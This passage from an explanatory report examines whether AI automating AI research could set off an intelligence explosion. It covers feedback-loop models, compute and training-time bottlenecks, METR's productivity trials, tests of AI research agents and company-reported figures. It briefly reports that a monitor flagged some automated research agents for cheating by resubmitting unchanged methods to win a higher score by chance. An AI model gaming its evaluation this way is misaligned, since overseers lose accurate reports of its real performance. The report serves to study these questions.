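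Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. They are least sure how much software can improve. They estimate that training the first such AI would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a person's brain performs while growing up and learning a profession, then guess how far better data and learning methods could surpass human learning. The model also does not account for a new approach to AI that would make progress much faster, or for the current approach ceasing to produce progress soon after AI takes over the research. They think AI progress over a year could easily average three times its recent speed and might average ten times, but not 30 times without such a new approach.

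### More researchers or better ones

Ord objects that models of this kind describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. They treat a more intelligent AI as equivalent to a larger number of copies. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that if numbers can always replace talent, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

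Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks and separates progress into capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI labour is plentiful, but the tasks that people still have to do slow research down. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour. An explosion therefore needs a return above 1 on both.

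In this model, an explosion can begin before AI can do every research task, as long as the share left to people shrinks quickly enough. Tadepalli estimates how quickly it shrinks from METR's time horizons and takes the figures for efficiency from earlier studies. He estimates a return on capability of 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and a return on efficiency of 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

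The model leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments, so this 49% is not a forecast that an explosion is as likely as not. The model is more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on how fast AI becomes more efficient, a rate for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. When Tadepalli sorts his simulations by this rate, none of the slowest fifth end in an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

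### Better chips and more chips

So far all the models have kept the number and quality of chips fixed, but AI could also improve both. That gives three feedback loops:

- **Software.** AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which make it a better researcher on the chips that already exist.
- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips, which run more or better AI.
- **Chip production.** AI and the money it earns help to build more chip factories, data centres and power stations, which allow companies to run more AI.

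The software loop is potentially the fastest, because a company can copy a better program to its existing chips without building anything. New chip designs have to be manufactured, and building a new factory takes years. All three loops can run at once. The chip technology loop is older than modern AI, since engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes.

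Davidson earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware historically, and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though Eth and Davidson warn that these figures may be too high. If they are roughly right, research on chips has had higher returns than research on software. A chip-technology explosion might therefore accelerate more with each round of improvement than a software explosion, but each round might take much longer.

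The supply of chips is also growing quickly without help from robots. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Investors expecting future profits have paid for much of this growth, so AI's earnings do not yet sustain the chip production loop.

### Measuring the whole chain

Cunningham and colleagues combine the software loop with economic loops, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more computing power and data. They leave research on better chips for future work. They draw AI progress as a diagram in which arrows connect quantities such as research effort, algorithms and AI capability. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. The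 central loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, from there to more research effort, and back to better algorithms. It sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r, except that research effort includes computing power as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year while research staff and computing power for experiments each roughly triple. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, based on how a model's ECI score rises with the computing power used to train it, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

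The remaining elasticity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies at that time had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or about 9% per point. Staff would have had to report roughly a tenfold gain to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also measures only the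 effect on people's own tasks, while research depends on computing power as well.

At 9% per point, the strength of the loop is about 0.6, which is too weak to sustain an acceleration. But if the strength stayed constant and companies kept adding staff and computing power at the same rate, the formula implies that progress would settle at 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times its pace without feedback. The economists expect the effect per point to keep rising, because recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

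The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimates that overall efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. Changing only that number raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per ECI point, which is below the estimated 9%. By the same calculation, a self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun. The paper also cites an estimate of 2.5-fold a year for the main training of the largest models, which raises the threshold to about 18%.

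Two of the paper's authors later described their calibration as "very loose" in a note for METR and said that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies have better data, but they have not published, for example, what share of their research budgets they spend on running AI researchers. The paper also lists as missing the amount of computing power companies have used to train their models since 2024.

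The loop could also weaken after an acceleration begins. AI may improve only some of the algorithms that training depends on, and the others would then limit progress. For instance, an algorithm that already uses chips at half their maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Such limits would produce a burst of progress that ends when the easy gains run out.

However, the economic loops add to the total. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, the economic loops need to contribute only a little over 0.4 for growth to accelerate. That acceleration would probably be slower than one driven by software alone, because part of it would have to wait for new factories and data centres.

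### Looking for a singularity in economic data

Nordhaus used economic statistics to test whether computing was about to cause explosive growth across the economy. He reasoned that there would be early signs, such as faster productivity growth and a growing share of income going to the owners of capital, including computers and software, rather than to workers. Most of his tests were negative, and in 2021 he concluded that such a singularity was not near.

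His data came from before ChatGPT, but later evidence also shows little effect on the economy so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

Such figures are evidence against an explosion already under way in the whole economy. They are much weaker evidence about the software loop, which could accelerate inside a few AI companies long before it affected national statistics. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to speed up in the near term in areas where a computer can check the results, such as programming and mathematics, than in most of the work that makes up GDP. If so, research at those companies could accelerate while all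 of Nordhaus's tests remained negative.

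## Computing power and training time as limits on the feedback

To test a new way of training an AI model, researchers have to train one, which takes chips. Growth models that count only research labour leave this out. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that a company that has just automated its research could run 20,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed. That amounts to the labour of a million people, each about as good as the tenth-best AI scientist alive. But on a fixed number of chips, they would have no more computing power for experiments than the people they replaced, and they might have less, since they run on chips themselves. Cunningham and colleagues therefore list computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models as separate possible bottlenecks.

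### How far labour can replace computing power

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a producer can use more of one input in place of another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and AI companies respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity of zero means the inputs only work in fixed proportions, as bicycle frames and wheels do, so extra frames are useless without extra wheels.

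Let L be research labour and K the computing power for research, both set to 1 today. The usual formula for effective research effort is

F = [a·L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity and a is the weight on labour. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = L^a · K^(1−a). If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. At 1 or above, it has none.

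For example, suppose labour rises 12-fold while computing power stays fixed, with weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on computing power. If σ is 1, research speeds up by a factor of 12^0.55, or about 3.9. If σ is 0.5, the exponents inside the brackets become −1, and research speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.55/12 + 0.45), or about 2. At that value of σ, even unlimited labour could speed research up only by a factor of 1/0.45, or about 2.2.

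Greenblatt raises each input to a power and multiplies the results, which means σ = 1. He guessed that AI researchers with a tenth of their computing power would work about 2.5 times more slowly. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, he gives computing power an exponent of 0.4 and labour the remaining 0.6. Todd reports Greenblatt's estimate that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive by spring 2026. With an exponent of 0.6, that gain speeds up research by only about a third.

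The elasticity also determines whether an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions for a company where AI does the research on a fixed number of chips. In terms of r, they are:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times the weight on labour is above 1 |
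| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu consider the condition for an explosion with an elasticity below 1 fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers alone could cause one. An elasticity of exactly 1 also makes an explosion much harder. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, r has to exceed 1.8. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, and most of that range is below 1.8.

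Computing power may matter even more than that. A forum summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power a weight of about two thirds, based on the growth of AI laboratories. That weight cuts the return on labour to a third of its original value, which puts the return below 1. Eth and Davidson's final range for r already includes a rougher allowance for the same problem.

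### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of the elasticity for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, then compared changes in computing power per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of computing.

They did this in two ways. One measures computing power in raw operations. The other measures it in frontier experiments, meaning the number of test runs near the size of the company's largest model that the company has enough computing power to do. The table shows the elasticities from their main analysis and from some of their checks.

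| Data | Raw computing power | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, the frontier version means that a million extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments. The raw version means that labour can replace computing power so easily that a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

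The results differ because a computing operation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier experiment, meaning a test run near the size of the largest models, became more expensive. As the price of computing power fell, companies bought so much more of it that wages made up a shrinking share of their costs, which suggests that computing power and labor can replace each other. But the largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

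We can't tell from the data which version is right, mainly because AI companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research. Based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The number of frontier experiments is research computing power divided by the size of the largest training run, so this assumption makes that number the same for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that their frontier estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

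The raw version has problems too. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the elasticity, but it did. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main ones, but calculating computing prices differently lowers the raw elasticity to 0.89, and the conclusion depends on whether it is above or below 1. Both versions also use headcounts that include sales and office staff, and wages that come partly from job advertisements.

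*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes answering the question more directly by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. If teams with a tenth of the chips do nearly as well as the others, labour can replace much of the computing power. Only an AI company could easily run such a trial at the relevant scale, and the trial would still test human researchers rather than AI systems doing research.

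### Whether chips would run short early or late

Without good estimates for AI research, sceptics have used figures from other industries. Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing and argued that a value this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson responds in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculates that, with equal weights on the two inputs, an elasticity of about 0.7 would cap software progress at six times its present speed. The cap rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1, to 32 times at 0.83 and about 1,000 times at 0.91.

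Davidson finds a cap below ten implausible because researchers with unlimited time could do much more with the chips they have. They could find bugs before a run starts, stop failing experiments early, choose only the most promising ideas and learn more from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of these savings, so figures from manufacturing may exaggerate the bottleneck.

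More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power as before, a company can run twice as many experiments with such models on the same chips. Sceptics reply that experiments have to be close to the size of the newest models, and that the number a company can run at that size does not rise. Davidson answers that this number has fallen for a decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against one of 0.7 or 0.8, because the number of researchers grew over the same decade and could have partly made up for the fall in experiments.

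Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with fewer and slower researchers than today's but the same total computing power. If it would make much less progress, they argue, then a company with more and faster researchers should make much more. For a company with 200,000 copies of the best human researcher, each thinking 50 times as fast, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggests a speed-up of at least tenfold and probably about twentyfold. That is possible under a cap of 32 but not under a cap of six. However, the comparison assumes that gains from adding labour continue in roughly the same way above today's level as below it. A sceptic can accept that a company with too few researchers would waste computing power and still think that today's companies already have nearly enough researchers to use theirs well.

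The formula may not hold for changes this large. Economists typically estimate elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more. Industries also reorganise to use whatever is plentiful, so elasticities tend to be higher over long periods than over a year or two, and AI researchers might reorganise their work in weeks. The formula also implies that, with an elasticity of 0.5 and the weights in the earlier example, unlimited chips would make today's researchers only 1.8 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with how much AI has gained from larger computers.

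Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of chips would slow an explosion only in its later stages. He considers the difference between the two values' effects small at first. By his formula, though, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress about 32-fold if the elasticity is 1 and only about tenfold if it is 0.83. The bottleneck would therefore already reduce the speed by about two thirds at a stage he counts as early. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could make training at least 100,000 times as effective within a year, despite the shortage of chips.

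Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose study of image recognition produced the estimate of 1.4 for r, are more sceptical. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* traces their main disagreement with the AI Futures Project to how much progress research would make on a fixed number of chips. Nobody can measure this yet, because computing power has grown throughout the history of AI, and no earlier technology offers a good comparison.

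Research may also contribute less to progress than people assume. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites official estimates that private research added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, when output per worker grew by 1.9% a year. This is a reason to doubt that automated research would transform the economy on its own. It is less relevant to AI software, which depends far more directly on research than a country's output does.

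### How long a training run takes

Even if a company has enough chips for experiments, it often can't use a new algorithm to make the AI systems doing its research more capable until the next full training run. Leading models take about three months to train. During that time, the existing model can keep improving algorithms, and the company can use some of the improvements immediately to run more copies. But by the time the new model is ready, its design is already three months old.

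A company can partly choose how long a training run lasts. A shorter run on the same chips uses less computing power and produces a weaker model, unless better algorithms make up the difference. Eth and Davidson give the example of a two-month run and a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency. The company could use a factor of three to cut the run to about twenty days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. It would have a strong reason to shorten its runs during an intelligence explosion, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

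The totals in the table depend heavily on how quickly training runs shorten. They include only the training time for successive models, not the research between runs.

| First run | Change from one run to the next | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 30 months | Never finished |
| 3 months | 20% shorter | 13 months | 15 months |
| 1 month | 20% shorter | 4.5 months | 5 months |

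Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Davidson estimated the delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If the first AI that can fully automate research takes three months to train, his simple models suggest that the explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months. If companies have already cut their training runs to a month or less by then, it could well take less than ten months. His spreadsheet gives longer delays than his theoretical analysis because the theory assumes that training runs have already become very short by the point where the spreadsheet starts.

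These calculations leave out improvements to a model after its main training run. Developers can train it further on particular skills, write better instructions for it, or build software around it that lets it use tools and divide up work. According to Eth and Davidson, one such technique often improves results in a particular area as much as multiplying the training computation by five would, and occasionally as much as multiplying it by a hundred. Such techniques could allow an explosion faster than Davidson's models predict. But each works best in certain areas, and nobody has shown that they could replace full training runs for many generations in a row.

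### The supply of chips and data

Companies will keep buying chips when AI takes over research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, though demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion a quarter.

If research keeps its share of the chips, a 2.6-fold increase in computing power makes it about 1.5 times faster in the version of the example with an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on research speed rises in proportion to computing power, from 2.2 to 5.8 times the original pace after a year. Research could then keep accelerating, but only as fast as the supply of chips allows.

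The dependence on chips would matter even without an intelligence explosion, because METR's time horizons lengthened while computing power was growing exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as the result of the computing power available for experiments. In this model, a slowdown in chip supply delays long time horizons in two ways, because training runs grow more slowly and better algorithms arrive later.

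Cunningham and colleagues treat data as another input, since a better algorithm is of little use without suitable data to learn from. AI can produce some of that data itself, most easily where a computer can check the answers. Work that only people can judge, or that depends on events in the physical world, supplies new data more slowly. Researchers don't yet know how much of the past improvement in software came from better data rather than better algorithms, so they can't say how soon a shortage of data would slow the feedback.

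## Trials and tests of AI on research work

Models of AI self-improvement depend on an estimate of how much AI helps with research. Economists call the factor by which AI raises a worker's output "uplift". The most reliable way to measure it is a randomised trial, which assigns at random when people may use AI, so that a consistent difference between their results with and without it must come from the AI.

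### METR's trials with programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported METR's first such trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, where outsiders can read the code and propose changes. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the project had over a million lines of code.

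Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or the number of changes, which can rise without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues avoided this by defining the tasks in advance and measuring the time they took.

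Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts outside the trial predicted even larger cuts, 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning specialists. The developers were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones, so they mainly misjudged how AI would affect their time.

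Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it often missed unwritten conventions in the code. The same tools might have saved time on a small new project, so the 19% slowdown is a poor estimate of AI's effect on programming in general and a worse one of its effect on AI research. The gap of almost 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates of AI's effect and its measured effect matters more here, because much of the evidence on AI research consists of people's own estimates.

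METR (2026) reported a second trial in February 2026, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, returning (10) | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new (47) | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so these results alone do not show that AI saved time. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

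Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them but cuts the other three to 12 minutes each. This reduces her total from 20 hours to 14.6, a saving of 27%. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they could not say exactly how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. As AI improves, people will give up more by working without it, so this kind of trial will become harder to run.

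### Speed, value and progress

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording, while the median for speed was 3 times. Respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, when a different group of people in the first trial were working more slowly with AI.

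There are reasons to discount these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

The gain in speed differs from the gain in value because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks quicker. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would once have taken a week. But she would never have spent a week on it, and it may add little to her project.

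A note by METR (2026) makes the difference precise with the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing code. AI speeds up only the coding. The value of the day's work is √(documents × pieces of code), so neither is much use without the other.

| Measure of uplift | Coding 2 times as fast | Coding 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old mix of tasks | 1.33× | 1.67× |
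| Value of a day's work | 1.41× | 2.24× |
| Time saved on the new mix of tasks | 1.50× | 3.00× |

The first row compares how long the engineer's former workload takes with and without AI. The last row does the same for the workload she chooses once she has AI, which contains more code. A person asked how long today's work would have taken without AI is estimating the figure in the last row, which overstates the gain in value. Estimates from records of people using AI can be higher still, because the records leave out the parts of the day when people work without AI (METR, 2026).

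Even a correct figure for value does not show how much AI speeds up research as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output did not rise in proportion. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision, so checking the code became the bottleneck. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes another study in which developers wrote much more code, but their releases of new software did not increase as much.

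AI research also depends on computing power for experiments, so doubling the value of every researcher's work would probably less than double its speed.

### Research with an automatic score

Another approach is to test AI systems on a research task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on every new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing checks that it works correctly. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

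The size of Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up depends on how inefficient the code was at the start, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. Code that a company has already spent months improving has much less room for further gains. Comparing Mythos Preview with earlier models and with people is more informative, because they all worked on the same task.

Agents that optimise code have fairly little choice of goal or method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 more freedom. The researchers chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each one in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, devised a training method, tried it on a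 small model for about half an hour and used the score to plan its next attempt.

The score on each safety test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5. The agents had to improve the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They found methods that worked for all ten problems, and each problem's top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

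Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers covered. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. A monitor flagged 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, usually because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

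In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. An AI system was improving a stronger one, as it would have to in recursive self-improvement. But the training was meant to improve the model's behavior, not its research ability, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same audit score that Chen and colleagues used for the comparison.

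### Research without one

Most tests of AI on AI research are scored automatically, including the earlier benchmark RE-Bench, a set of seven engineering problems in machine learning. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

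They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They had also started with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had first tried. But they tested them on small artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

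Other AI systems also reviewed the agents' drafts and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again. This suggests that AI may be better at criticising research than at doing it. However, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, and both final papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether that reviewer would have recognised a good paper.

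The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the study's designers had also said publicly that runaway self-improvement was unlikely any time soon. The researchers repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures. Before the study, twelve of their colleagues had given a median 30% chance that the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections surprised few of them. Most had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors.

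Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement on a smaller scale. It deliberately picked 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher was about to make a bad choice, and asked models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

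The evidence that AI can do research is strong for work a computer can score, and much weaker for work that requires choosing a question or judging whether an answer is good. The second kind of work is also harder to test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Graders in a trial could miss the same errors.

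The more often AI research needs such judgement, the more these weaknesses would slow self-improvement. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that models already do this well. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the open-ended skills they tested may not be essential to faster AI research.

### A trial of the feedback itself

None of these studies measures whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to sustain an acceleration. A direct trial would randomly assign older or newer models to similar research teams with the same computing power and let the teams work for several months. It would then measure how much each team improved the training of the next model, for instance by reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Repeating the trial with the next model would show whether the gains were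 growing or shrinking.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, that is, gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had AI and worked on the same task, so the result could not be skewed by people refusing to work without AI or holding back the tasks on which it helped most.

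The task was short, though, and a computer could score it, so the gain on research as a whole may be much smaller. To meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a model five ECI points better than its predecessor would have to double the productivity of all AI research, including the choice of what to work on.

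## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies could measure this feedback better than any outside trial could, because they know what each of their models can do, how much computing power went into it and how researchers used earlier models to build it. For most of 2026, outsiders saw only the figures that companies chose to publish. In November, METR reported on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

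### The companies' own measures

Tom's Hardware reported that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. This is weak evidence that Claude speeds up the work, because the share would be just as high if Claude wrote the code engineers used to write and no project finished sooner.

The amount of code engineers produce provides a little more evidence. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

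Kwa (2026), a note by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, estimates how much writing eight times as much code would increase a researcher's output. Kwa assumed that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, then applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree.

In the earlier example of an engineer who writes both documents and code, the gain from writing more code depends heavily on the assumptions. The value of her day is √(documents × pieces of code), so if she writes eight times as much code and the same number of documents, her day is √8, or about 2.8, times as valuable. If half of the new lines are padding, the value only doubles. If code counts for a quarter of the value instead of half, eight times as much code makes her day only 1.7 times as valuable.

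Research as a whole speeds up by less, because it also depends on computing power. With the earlier weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on computing power, and no extra chips, doubling the output of labour speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Doubling the speed of research takes a 3.5-fold increase in the output of labour.

Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means AI helps Anthropic as much as if all its technical employees worked four times as fast without it, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt considers a gain that large very unlikely.

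In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The percentage also doesn't measure how much this work contributes to progress. If Claude leads the easiest quarter of the projects, people may still make most of the advances.

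OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Its agents succeeded on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, which suggests that the intern is unreliable. People had to step in on more than half of those successes, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

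Anthropic released its figures on code days after it filed to sell shares to the public, and no outsider had audited them at the time. Fast progress attracts investors, so the company had a reason to choose impressive measures, although it also published the caveat about lines of code.

### Anthropic's risk reports

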